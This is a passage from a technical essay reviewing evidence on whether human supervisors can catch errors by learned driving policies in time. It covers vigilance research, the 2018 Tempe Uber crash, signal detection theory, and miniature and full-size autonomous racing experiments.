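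Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. New Atlas reported that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes in a follow-up that Rice University (2019) publicised.

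The researchers' explanations differ. In the New Atlas report, DeLucia thinks people get used to the car driving and become complacent. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the cause was how much attention the task demanded, and his participants rated it as demanding and stressful. If complacency is the problem, supervisors need more to do, but if the task wears them out, they need shorter shifts and extra work will make matters worse. Both explanations could apply to the same person at different times of day.

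Even an attentive supervisor may lack the information needed to take over well, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation and acts on very little information. She also argued that skills fade when people stop using them. On a track, a supervisor who has only watched for an hour has not felt how the tyres have warmed up or how much grip a corner offers, and may not have driven at the limit for weeks.

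Inattention becomes more dangerous as training progresses and mistakes become rarer. The Twizy's driver had to take over about every three seconds at first, and so had no time to become bored. The danger is greater once the policy makes only one mistake every few hundred laps. Someone supervising a race car has more to look at than someone watching a radar screen, but after seeing the policy take corner after corner correctly, they may be just as likely to stop expecting a mistake.

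### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the operator to step in when the software failed, but Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see the woman in time. The Volvo's own emergency braking and driver-alertness systems did not operate while Uber's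 software was driving.

An attentive person would probably have had time to act. NTSB recorded that street lights lit the road, and the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which is twice the average takeover time in the simulator experiments. A person may not have seen her as early as the sensors did, but Uber told NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. An operator who waited for a warning from the software would have had much less time. If the warning had come 1.2 seconds before impact, an operator who reacted in 0.83 seconds, the average for Google's test drivers, would have taken control with less than 0.4 seconds left.

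The crash is a poor example of the vigilance decrement in its simple form, though it is often used to illustrate the idea. According to NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, well short of Bainbridge's half hour. She had also stopped looking at the road, rather than watching it and failing to take it in. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* suggests a connection between these two lapses, since people whose vigilance has declined are more likely to turn to something else.

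Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut its crews from two safety drivers to one, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, kept two. A second person in the car might have noticed that the operator was not watching the road, which is easier to spot than a pedestrian in the dark. The NTSB also found that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

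### Why fast driving is hard to judge

Even a fully attentive supervisor has to tell bad driving from good. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying such judgements, separates how well the supervisor can tell the two apart from how ready they are to act.

Suppose the supervisor sums up each approach to a corner with a number that measures how alarming it looks. Correct approaches vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and approaches that will end in a crash vary by the same amount around a higher average, $d'$. The supervisor intervenes whenever the number exceeds a threshold $c$. Then

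$$\text{share of good driving interrupted} = 1-\Phi(c), \qquad \text{share of errors missed} = \Phi(c-d')$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. Lowering $c$ reduces the misses and adds false alarms. Only a larger $d'$ can reduce both.

$d'$ is large at low speed, because a car leaving its lane at 10 km/h looks very different from one staying in it. Near the limit of grip, correct driving begins to look like an error, because a fast policy brakes late, uses the full width of the track and lets the tyres slip a little, as does a policy that is about to crash. The table uses invented values of $d'$ to show the consequence.

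| Share of errors missed | Good driving interrupted, $d'=4$ (slow car) | Good driving interrupted, $d'=2$ (fast car) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 5% | 1% | 36% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |

If the policy gets one corner in a hundred wrong and a supervisor misses 5% of those errors, the supervisor will catch nine or ten bad approaches in every 1,000 corners. To do so, the supervisor will also interrupt about 360 good approaches in the fast car, compared with about nine in the slow car.

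Higher speed also leaves the supervisor less time to look. If each glance adds independent evidence, $d'$ grows with the square root of the number of glances, so a supervisor with a quarter of the time has half the $d'$. That alone would account for the difference between the two columns. Mole and colleagues think their participants may have responded by adding up small signs of error until the total was large enough. In a fast car, a supervisor who waits for more evidence has less of the time budget left.

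False alarms can come from sound judgment as well as from nerves. If a crash costs 100 times as much as a needless interruption, intervening whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 1% minimizes the expected cost. A supervisor who follows this rule with an expensive car will interrupt a lot of good driving.

None of the experiments above measured $d'$ for a race car. Greenlee's simulator task came closest to the judgement a race car's supervisor makes, since participants had to tell cars that had stopped safely at a junction from cars that stuck out dangerously into their lane. He told KTTZ that the size of the decline over time depended on the task's difficulty and complexity. If that holds on a track, the supervisor of a fast car has a harder judgement to make and gets worse at it sooner.

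### Late and tired corrections in training

Researchers who train policies from interventions acknowledge most of these limits, usually in passing. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable for domains in which the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". They did not test at what point it becomes unsuitable. Unlike racing at the limit, their task of weaving between stationary cars gave the human an obvious error to look for.

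Li and colleagues, who developed HACO, graded its penalty because people intervene late. The graded penalty limits the damage from blaming the wrong action, but it does not identify the action that was at fault. If a person takes 1.1 seconds to respond, as in the simulator experiment, and the policy acts ten times a second, the intervention comes about 11 steps after the mistake. At 250 km/h the car covers 76 metres in that time, so the mistake may have happened on the straight and the intervention in the corner.

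Li and colleagues warn that too many demands exhaust the expert, who then gives wrong or delayed feedback. Wu and colleagues, who developed Hug-DRL, also describe long-term supervision as exhausting. They add that some earlier methods had to slow the simulation down to suit human reactions.

### Supervising over a link

When a remote operator watches through a camera, the link delays both the incoming picture and the outgoing command. If each delay were a tenth of a second, a car at 250 km/h would travel about 14 metres during the two. The delays would also take up two fifths of a half-second time budget before the operator had noticed or judged anything. An operator at the trackside who sees the car directly avoids the picture delay.

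The delay also makes steering difficult after the operator takes over. Kelly and colleagues note that people are sensitive to even small time delays. They describe overcorrection in aircraft pilots, which could also affect an operator steering from a delayed image. A stop button avoids this problem because the operator presses it only once.

Unlike a safety driver, a remote operator also cannot feel the car begin to slide, but there is little evidence on how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time. Participants averaged 2.57 seconds in real cars and simulators with moving platforms, and 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators. But most of these takeovers followed an alarm, so participants usually did not need to feel anything to notice the problem. Mole and colleagues gave their participants no alarm, motion or vehicle sounds.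 They suspect that the lack of motion and sound may have slowed participants down, but they did not test this by adding either one.

### When supervisors do better

The case against human supervision is weaker when the supervisors are trained and expect trouble. Google's drivers covered 424,331 miles in autonomous mode in the period that Dixit and colleagues studied, and none of the reported accidents was the autonomous car's fault. The company reported 69 occasions on which drivers took over for safety reasons without an alert. Its simulations showed that 13 of these would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. These drivers noticed errors unaided and in time, but they were driving in ordinary traffic, and the reports do not give their response times.

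People also seem to need little preparation to spot an obvious danger straight ahead. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had participants look away from the road for different lengths of time and then press a button as soon as they saw a hazard. How long they looked away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they detected them. A stationary car ahead would capture attention, but a policy entering a corner slightly too fast probably would not, because only the speed has changed.

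Race teams can also keep sessions short to limit fatigue, but a 20-minute session does not avoid the decline in vigilance, because most of it comes early. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, which recorded drivers' brain activity, also reports reduced attention over short periods. Taking frequent breaks may help more than shortening the day.

It is uncertain how much of this evidence applies on a race track. Zhang and colleagues warn that times measured in simulators may differ from those in real cars, although the direction of an effect probably carries over. People may react more slowly in a simulator because nothing can hurt them. Practice, anticipation and audible alarms will therefore probably help a race supervisor, but the time they save may differ. Zhang and colleagues also could not examine the effect of driving speed, and the car in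 Mole's study moved at 8 m/s, about a ninth of the speed of a race car at 250 km/h.

The most promising way around these limits is to use a known track, where the supervisor can decide in advance what counts as an error. Suppose the race car has to slow from 250 to 100 km/h for a corner, which takes at least 101 metres. The supervisor picks a marker further back and brakes if the policy has not started braking by the time the car reaches it. This replaces a difficult judgement with a simple check, closer to the task in an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, where people took 0.87 seconds to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. The car covers 60 metres in that time, so the marker has to be about 161 metres before the corner. The policy must then start braking at the marker every time, more gently than the tyres allow, and loses nearly 0.4 seconds at each such corner compared with braking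 as late as possible.

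## Human supervision in miniature racing

A miniature race car can crash without hurting anybody, so researchers can let a learned policy drive one fast while a remote operator beside the track holds a stop button. Such experiments could settle part of the dispute about speed, because a scale car's time budget, about 1.4 seconds in the earlier example, is close to human takeover times. But researchers have often left supervision to software and used a person only for a demonstration lap or when the software fails.

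### Stopping the AutoRally car

People did stop a fast car in experiments by Pan and colleagues. Their 1/5-scale AutoRally car is a metre long and weighs 22 kg. It drove round an elliptical dirt track about 3 metres wide, averaging roughly 6 m/s and reaching 8 m/s at most. In terms of grip, 8 m/s in this car corresponds to about 64 km/h in a full-size one. The policy read wheel speeds and images from one camera, and returned steering and throttle commands 50 times a second.

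During training, a person watched the car and ended the run remotely, with a run-stop button or a radio transmitter, when it was about to crash. The policy learned from a model predictive controller, a program that uses a mathematical model of the car to plan the next two seconds of driving, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The controller relied on satellite positioning and motion sensors that cost over $6,000, whereas the policy's sensors cost under $500.

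Pan and colleagues did not use a human teacher because off-road drivers depend on instant feedback from the car to correct for bumps and slides. One way to collect human labels for DAgger is to show a person the recorded images one at a time, but Pan and colleagues judged this counter-intuitive and inefficient because a single image does not show how the car is moving. Their own network had a similar difficulty, as it imitated its algorithmic teacher less accurately from images alone than when it also received the wheel speeds.

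The other reason is mathematical. Suppose the policy differs slightly from its teacher at each step of a run of $T$ steps. If it learned from situations that it reached itself (online imitation learning), its total shortfall in performance relative to the teacher grows at most in proportion to $T$. If it learned only from recordings of the teacher's driving (batch imitation learning), the shortfall can grow in proportion to $T^2$, because errors compound. But the first limit holds only if the teacher recovers steadily from any small disturbance. An algorithm can do this, whereas inconsistent human labels can make online learning as bad as batch learning.

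Both kinds of learning used the same amount of data so that they could be compared. Online learning began with a policy trained on 3,000 steps of the algorithm's driving and added a minute of driving in each of three rounds. In those rounds, the algorithm chose each action with a probability of 60%, then 36% and finally 21%. A human driver would feel this switching as the lag that Kelly and colleagues objected to, but it is not a problem for an algorithm that calculates every action afresh. Completion in the table is the share of a one-minute test that the car drove before crashing, averaged over three tests.

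| Training steps | Batch: average speed | Batch: completion | Online: average speed | Online: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | – | – |
| 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 100% |
| 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 5.89 m/s | 100% |
| 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 6.07 m/s | 100% |

The online policies completed every test at about the algorithm's speed of 6.05 m/s. The batch policy trained on the least data also completed its tests, but drove about 1 m/s slower. The batch policies trained on more data nearly matched the algorithm's speed but crashed. Each policy that completed its tests drove for only three minutes, so by the rule for error-free runs, its true crash rate could still be up to about one a minute.

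These figures measure the policies, not the people who guarded the car. Pan and colleagues left interrupted runs out of the training data, so interventions protected the car but, unlike takeovers in Kendall's scheme, did not help train the policy. The step counts in the table therefore omit any run that ended in an intervention.

Late interventions mattered less than they would on most tracks, because the course was lined with soft plastic tubes that gave way when the car hit them. In the final tests, someone ended a run only after the car had hit the tubes. The car was still at risk, since Pan and colleagues say a single poor decision can break it and require weeks of repairs. The people at the trackside evidently stopped enough bad runs for the project to finish, which is some evidence that a remote operator can protect a car at this speed. However, it does not show how often operators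 miss errors.

### An algorithm in the human's place

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, compared behavioural cloning, DAgger, HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning on the F1TENTH platform. HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning assume a human who decides when to take over, but in this study a pure-pursuit controller, which steers towards a point a little way ahead on a chosen line, filled that role. All of the training happened in a simulator, and no human supervised it. Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht nevertheless cite the paper as a case of human supervision in miniature racing.

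At every step, the controller and the policy each proposed a speed and a steering angle. If the speeds differed by more than 1 or the steering angles by more than 0.1 (presumably in metres per second and radians), the controller took over, even if the policy's choice was harmless. No person could apply this rule, because it compares the two commands before the car moves.

Sun and colleagues trained policies with the controller driving at three different speeds. The table gives the policies' lap times on the training track.

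| Controller's average speed | DAgger | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.79 m/s | 34.34 s | 33.78 s | 33.50 s |
| 6.39 m/s | 25.85 s | 25.06 s | 25.22 s |
| 8.24 m/s | failed | failed | 20.40 s |

Behavioural cloning also failed at the highest speed, 8.24 m/s, where the controller itself took 19.69 seconds. Three of the four methods therefore failed at that speed, including one whose supervisor had no reaction time and never tired. Speed makes driving harder to learn as well as harder to supervise, so if a policy failed to learn under a human supervisor at that speed, that alone would not show that the human had been too slow.

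The real car drove at only 3 m/s. The cloned policy covered 6.44 metres and the DAgger policy 8.49, while the HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning policies each covered about 38. The only policy to complete a lap had trained first with HG-DAgger and then by reinforcement learning. Because nobody trained or corrected these policies on the real car, the distances mainly show how well each policy transferred from the simulator. They also suggest that examples from takeovers are more useful than other examples, at least when the supervisor is an algorithm.

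Sun and colleagues also considered methods in which the policy alerts the supervisor when it needs help, so that the supervisor need not watch constantly. They rejected these for racing because there is so little time to react, and thought the car's speed and inertia would probably cause a crash, but they did not test this. The argument is reasonable for a person who has stopped watching. Even Google's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert, and a car at 8.24 m/s covers nearly 7 metres in that time. But a supervisor who takes over unprompted also needs time to react, and must first notice the error. Constant watching helps only if the supervisor can see trouble coming before the policy would have sent an alert.

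### Ending the run after the error

If the car is small and slow enough, the supervisor does not have to prevent errors. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) trained a Donkey Car, a self-driving model car built from about $250 worth of parts, on three small tracks twice as wide as the car. A program distinguished the dark track from its lighter surroundings and ended the episode when the car appeared to have driven off. A person ended the episode only if the program failed, although Viitala, Boney and colleagues write that the car learns from "human disengagements".

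In the first task, the car moved at a fixed 0.5 m/s and the policy only steered. The policy earned 1 point per step and lost 10 for leaving the track. A perfect run of three laps scored 1,000. The better of two reinforcement learning algorithms reached that score on every track within five minutes of driving. The other needed almost twice as many disengagements.

The human only had to recognise that a slow car had already left the track, which is about as easy as such a judgement can be. A delay could still spoil the training signal. The policy acted 20 times a second, so a person who took one second to end an episode would give it 20 points for driving off the track, twice the penalty.

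In a later task the policy also controlled the speed, and the researchers drove the car as fast as they could with a joystick. Their laps averaged 5.82 seconds. A policy that imitated human driving took 6.62 seconds, and the two reinforcement learning policies took 5.79 and 4.92 seconds. The fastest policy averaged roughly 1.4 m/s on a track about 7 metres long. Its trainers could not have demonstrated such a lap, but a person can signal that the car has left the track without being able to drive that fast.

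In an experiment from *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a human teacher corrected a Duckiebot, a small robot car, while it learned to choose its steering and forward speed from camera images. Each episode ended after 30 seconds, or earlier if the robot left the track or, in a harder version of the task, the right-hand lane. The robot learned quickly from the corrections alone, without a reward function. However, lane-keeping is much easier to judge than cornering near the limit of grip.

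### Practice without a supervisor

If crashes do little damage, software can get the car moving again instead of a person. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a 1/10-scale car without any human interventions, which they consider time-consuming and expensive. The car learned to drive five indoor and outdoor courses of up to 120 metres.

People did their part before the car began practising. The network that interpreted the camera images had learned from recordings of a different robot, which people had driven slowly in other places. On each new course, a person drove one slow lap, and software derived a few checkpoints from it. The car then practised alone, and its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint minus penalties for collisions and for getting stuck. The software counted a sideways acceleration above a set threshold as a collision, and a car that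 had moved less than half a metre in three seconds as stuck. In either case, it picked a random steering angle and reversed the car a short distance before the policy resumed driving.

This procedure does not prevent crashes. On the tightest indoor course, the car had 126 collisions in about 46 laps, though none in the last five. For safety, Stachowicz and colleagues capped its speed at 3.5 m/s indoors and 4.5 m/s outdoors, far below its mechanical top speed of nearly 30 m/s. They warn that their system has no special handling for unfamiliar situations, and that such handling would probably be essential for larger vehicles that can seriously damage themselves.

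Without the one human lap, the car needed 239 seconds instead of 117 to complete its first lap of that course, and its best lap was 16.0 seconds instead of 10.9. A policy trained only on 15 minutes of recorded expert human driving, with no practice of its own, never completed a lap. In a simulated version of the experiment, removing the automatic recovery more than doubled the time to the first lap because the car kept getting stuck.

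In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained an F1TENTH car on board without the speed cap. An earlier car they describe took three hours to learn an oval and reached about 2 m/s. Theirs exceeded 6.5 m/s after 20 to 33 minutes of training, the life of one battery. In terms of grip, that speed is equivalent to about 74 km/h in a full-size car. A conventional controller steers the car along a racing line, and the policy adds a correction to the controller's commands. The correction can change the steering by up to 0.15 radians (about 9°) and the speed by −0.5 to +2 m/s.

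Software also intervenes, switching the policy off if the middle of the rear axle crosses the track boundary or if the car's heading differs too much from that of the racing line. The conventional controller then drives alone until the car is within 10 cm of the racing line, and the policy resumes a second later. The permitted difference in heading stays between 30° and 90°. It grows by about 3° after a clean lap and shrinks by the same amount when the car crosses the boundary.

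A human supervisor who needs one second to react could not wait for a 30° error, because the limit for the illustrative scale car was about 6.6°. Hildisch and colleagues could set a wider limit because their software reacts much faster than a person and their boundary is a virtual line with run-off space beyond it. Even with the grippier of their two sets of tyres, a car at 6.5 m/s needs nearly 60 cm of sideways room to turn back from 30°.

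They also accounted for the delay between a mistake and the intervention that follows it. When the software switches the policy off, it lowers the recorded rewards for the last ten steps, which cover one second of driving. The penalty is largest for the most recent step and shrinks by a tenth of that amount with each step further back. In simulation, this made results more consistent between training sessions but did not clearly improve average lap time. The same adjustment could be useful with a human supervisor, who would intervene later than the software, but the number of steps would have to suit the person's reaction time.

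On the main track, the policy reduced the best lap time from the conventional controller's 10.41 seconds to 9.26. Three separately trained policies crossed the boundary twice in total before each had completed 20 clean laps, whereas the controller alone never crossed it. When the researchers moved the policies to a different track without further training, two of the three became so unstable that the researchers had to end the runs, so people still decided when a policy had failed altogether.

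Other software intervenes before the car reaches the boundary. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) combines such software with DAgger and an algorithmic teacher for "completely automated safe training" on a physical car. Evans and colleagues used similar software while training an F1TENTH car at 2 m/s.

### Watching from outside or through a camera

The FastRLAP experiments also included human drivers, whose results bear on what a remote operator can judge. On the tightest indoor course, people drove the car either while watching it from outside or through a first-person view similar to the policy's. Drivers watching from outside had a best lap of 7.3 seconds and a median of zero collisions per lap, compared with 11.1 seconds and two collisions in first person.

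Driving is a different task from supervising, and the comparison does not separate the effects of a narrower view and any video delay. Still, an operator who cannot place the car accurately through a camera will probably also struggle to see when a policy has misplaced it. Trackside operators of miniature cars have a better view, which would be hard to match on a full-size circuit because the car is soon far away.

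The driver's view also affects how much a person can teach the policy. People watching the car from outside drove a faster best lap than the policy on four of the five real courses. Stachowicz and colleagues compared the two views on one course, where the human's best first-person lap was slightly slower than the policy's 10.9 seconds. A policy that copied the first-person driver would have had little speed to gain there.

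### Timing the supervisor

Pan and colleagues chose software because they doubted the quality of human labels, Stachowicz and colleagues because they wanted to save labour, and Hildisch and colleagues because they wanted to train without interruption. The reasons they gave mostly do not concern human reaction time, so their choice of software is weak evidence that people are too slow. The evidence that people are fast enough is also weak. Human guards supervised the AutoRally car at up to 8 m/s, but it also had soft barriers to catch it when the guards were late. In the Donkey Car experiments, a late decision could spoil some training data but could not cause a crash.

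A miniature car would be a good way to collect the missing data on whether supervisors intervene in time. An F1TENTH car can track its own position on a map, so researchers could record when the supervisor pressed the button and work out afterwards whether the car was still in a recoverable state. They would also have to count needless interventions, because a supervisor could avoid missing any errors by stopping every run. By the rule for error-free runs, catching 60 out of 60 errors would show with 95% confidence that the supervisor's miss rate is below about 5%.

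Early in training, 22 laps would be enough to collect 60 errors at the FastRLAP car's average of 2.7 collisions per lap on the tight course. But a supervisor expects errors at that stage, and catching rare ones later is a harder test. If the policy fails once in a hundred laps, collecting 60 errors takes 6,000 laps. That is about 16 hours of driving and 30 to 50 battery charges at the 9.56 seconds per lap that Hildisch and colleagues' policies averaged on their main track. Researchers could shorten the test by adding steering errors on purpose, as Mole and colleagues did in their simulator, but the supervisor would then see an error every few laps, and the test would no longer measure how well they catch rare ones.

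## Human supervision in full-size racing

Evans and colleagues cite the lane-following experiment by Kendall and colleagues as human supervision in full-size racing. That experiment did not involve racing, and it limited its car, a Twizy, to 10 km/h, although the car can reach 80 km/h. Evans and colleagues describe such work more accurately in their introduction, where they list human intervention among safety methods that researchers have applied "in low-performance contexts" and that "do not scale to high-speed racing". The experiment supports the first statement but not the second, because nobody tried to drive the car fast.

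Learned controllers have driven full-size cars on race tracks in other projects, mostly at ordinary road speeds. The driverless race cars that reach 250 km/h rely mainly on conventional planning and control, so they provide only indirect evidence about supervising a learned policy.

### Steering along a planned path

Stanford University's Dynamic Design Lab has two road cars that can drive themselves at the limit of grip, an Audi TTS called Shelley and a Volkswagen GTI called Niki. A conventional controller calculates the steering from equations of motion, and engineers have to give it a value for the grip between tyre and road. Because grip varies and is hard to predict, Nathan Spielberg and his colleagues tried a neural network instead.

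Stanford researchers trained a neural network on 200,000 trajectories generated from physics, and on recordings of real driving at Thunderhill Raceway in California and on ice near the Arctic Circle, according to Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019). The network can use the car's recent movements to adjust to the available grip without being given a figure for it. Brown, Kapania and colleagues (2019) published the data and the code that runs the controller on a car in *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving*.

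The network controlled only the steering. The car located itself with precise satellite positioning and motion sensors, and did not have to interpret camera images. The researchers chose an oval path and guided the speed, which was about 46 mph (74 km/h) on the straights and 25 mph (40 km/h) in the curves, according to Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits*. People had therefore already decided how fast to enter each corner, which is the decision a supervisor finds hardest to check in time. Anyone in the driver's seat could know the correct line and speed at every point and only had to watch for departures from them.

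The lower speed also gave the safety driver more time to react than a race would. With two metres to spare and 9 m/s² of grip, a car that drifts off a straight at 5° and 74 km/h has a time budget of about one second, twice that of the race car at 250 km/h in the earlier example. A safety driver with both hands near the wheel might be able to intervene in that time. The experiment shows that a network can steer near the limit of grip, but because the published accounts report no takeovers, it does not show how reliably a person could catch the network's mistakes.

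The comparison with a human driver is evidence for conventional control, not for the network. Popular Science reports that the autonomous system was about as good as a person told to drive as fast as possible. In Stanford University's more detailed account, the car that matched a skilled amateur's lap times over ten trials was Shelley, which used the physics-based controller without the network. The network ran in Niki, where it performed about as well as the physics-based controller did in the same car.

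The researchers also warned that their network performs poorly in conditions it was not trained on. A safety driver would be needed most on an unfamiliar surface, but there the car may begin to slide with little warning, and the driver can't estimate the grip any better than the network can.

In later work, the lab put a learned model inside a predictive controller. The network predicts how the car will respond to different commands, and conventional optimisation chooses among them. In the conference talk *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, Spielberg (2022) reports that the learned model matched a physics-based model on high-grip surfaces and outperformed it on slippery ones. On an ice track, the car stayed within 20 cm of its intended path.

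Such a controller could make supervision easier because it plans ahead. If the car displayed its planned path and speed, a supervisor could see before the braking point that the plan did not include braking for the corner. A policy that returns only the next steering and speed command gives no such warning. The display would still depend on the accuracy of the learned model, which could plan a line that looks sensible but that the tyres cannot follow.

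### Drifting with and without a learned policy

In drifting, the driver deliberately slides the rear tyres and steers against the slide. Toyota Research Institute worked on automated drifting with the Stanford lab and GReddy, a car-tuning company, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. *Test Car 'Drifts' Autonomously in World First* (Finlay, 2022) describes a Toyota Supra that drifted around obstacles at Thunderhill. According to Toyota's *Test Car Drifts Autonomously on a Closed Course*, the car used nonlinear model predictive control, a conventional method that recalculated the whole trajectory every twentieth of a second. The institute aimed to give ordinary drivers a professional's reflexes in an emergency, which would reverse the roles in human supervision because the software would rescue the person.

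Two years later the institute did use a learned policy. In *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024) trained policies to drift a modified Supra and a nearly standard Lexus LC 500. The policies controlled the steering angle and engine torque but not the brakes. Onboard software estimated the car's position and motion from satellite positioning and motion sensors, and engineers supplied the track boundaries and a few waypoints for the car to hit.

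The policy learned by trial and error entirely in simulation. Djeumou and colleagues first recorded 17 attempts at drifting with the Supra and 21 with the Lexus, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. They used these recordings to build a learned simulator of each car that also estimated the uncertainty of its predictions. The policy then trained in 2,048 simulated copies at once. Its reward increased with the energy that the sliding rear tyres absorbed, with progress and with passing close to the waypoints, and decreased with jerky driving and with approaching the edge of the track. An episode ended automatically if the simulated car left the track or went backwards. A person in the real car would therefore have been there only for safety, not to train the policy.

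On the real Supra, the policies missed their waypoints by 17 to 49 cm on average and stayed within the track boundaries in all the runs shown. The plotted speeds are roughly 6 to 15 m/s (22 to 54 km/h). At one point the car travelled at 63° to the direction it was pointing.

The reward encouraged that angle, which would be an obvious error in ordinary driving. A supervisor therefore has to ignore the most visible sign of lost control and judge whether the slide will end in the right place. Even at these speeds, there can be little time to judge. Some waypoints were only half a metre from the track edge, and a car there travelling at 15 m/s and heading 5° towards the edge would reach it in under 0.4 seconds.

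Djeumou and colleagues also changed the tyres. They trained a policy in a simulator built only from drives on one type of tyre, then ran it on the Lexus with another. The car often spun or left the track. A policy trained on data from both types drifted smoothly on either. The team knew which tyres were on the car before it moved, so foreseeing the failure did not require quick reflexes. For a known change like this, a person who checks the car against the training conditions can prevent more errors than one who waits for the slide. But track temperature and tyre wear also change grip during a run, after that check is done.

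### Learning on a full-size race car

In the nearest full-size counterpart to the miniature experiments, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, 2026) adapted a learned controller on an autonomous race car with less than an hour of real driving. They believe they are the first to pretrain a world model in simulation and then adapt it on a full-size autonomous race car.

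A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Remonda and colleagues trained theirs on two kinds of simulated driving, one from a simple set of vehicle equations and one from the detailed racing game Assetto Corsa. On the track, the controller imagines several short sequences of actions, scores each and carries out the start of the best. The score of a sequence of $H$ steps is

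$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big(\hat r_h-\lambda u_h\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar Q_H-\lambda u_H\big)$$

where $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step $h$ and $\bar Q_H$ is the estimated value of everything after the last step. Several networks estimate that value separately, and $u_h$ measures how much they disagree. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement, so the controller avoids actions whose results it cannot predict well. After each run, the researchers retrained the model on a mixture of simulated and real driving, and gradually raised the share of real driving to half.

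They did this in four stages on an oval. Before the first stage, they recorded 11 minutes of fixed manoeuvres, such as full acceleration and driving in circles. Each later stage also started with the data from earlier stages. A time in the table was valid only if the car finished and went less than one metre beyond the track limits.

| Stage | Real driving recorded beforehand | Successful runs | Average speed | Best valid time |
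|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min | 3 of 8 | 11.0 m/s | none |
| 2 | 18 min | 5 of 8 | 14.6 m/s | 51.43 s |
| 3 | 39 min | 6 of 8 | 13.6 m/s | 50.18 s |
| 4 | 44 min | 8 of 8 | 15.4 m/s | 49.55 s |
| Conventional predictive controller | – | all | 14.3 m/s | 52.47 s |

By the last stage, the learned controller was almost three seconds faster than the conventional one. Eight successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%. The race car averaged 40 to 55 km/h, below what most people would call racing speed, and there were no other cars on the oval.

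Ten of the 32 runs failed, but the project continued. This result is more encouraging for supervised training than the Twizy result because it involved a real race car driven with the goal of reaching the limit of grip. However, the track's run-off gave the car room for error. In the first stage, the car's largest excursion beyond the track limits in each run averaged 1.5 metres, which would have meant hitting the wall on a track without run-off.

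One reported case resembles an intervention. When Remonda and colleagues tried the method without any simulated data, the car drove erratically and the run ended early for safety. They do not say whether a person or a program stopped it, or how long the car had been driving erratically. Erratic driving is in any case among the easiest failures to recognise.

Their simulated tests at Silverstone, a British Grand Prix circuit, suggest that pretraining would let a supervisor intervene far less often. Without it, the simulated car left the track or stalled about every 50 metres and never completed a valid lap. After pretraining on both kinds of simulated data, it averaged about 111 km between failures while it adapted. That is about 19 laps, or 35 minutes at the pace of its best lap, which averaged nearly 190 km/h.

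A human supervisor could not let the untrained car go fast. The pretrained car would be worth supervising, but the supervisor would have to stay alert for roughly half an hour between failures, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively for a rare event.

### Cars with nobody inside

The fastest driverless race cars have no room for a safety driver because computers and sensors fill the cockpit. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) names two international competitions for these cars, the Indy Autonomous Challenge in the United States and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League. It describes the usual software as a planner, which uses track and car data to compute the best trajectory, and a controller, which follows it. Remonda and colleagues credit predictive control with strong results on full-size race cars, but note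 that engineers have to build its models carefully and small errors in modeled grip can make it fail near the limit.

Learned components are entering this software one at a time. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a network for the Dallara AV-21, the car used in the Indy Autonomous Challenge. The network takes 12 measurements as input and sets a single decay parameter between 0.05 and 1. It has run only in a simulator, on models of real circuits such as Indianapolis and Monza.

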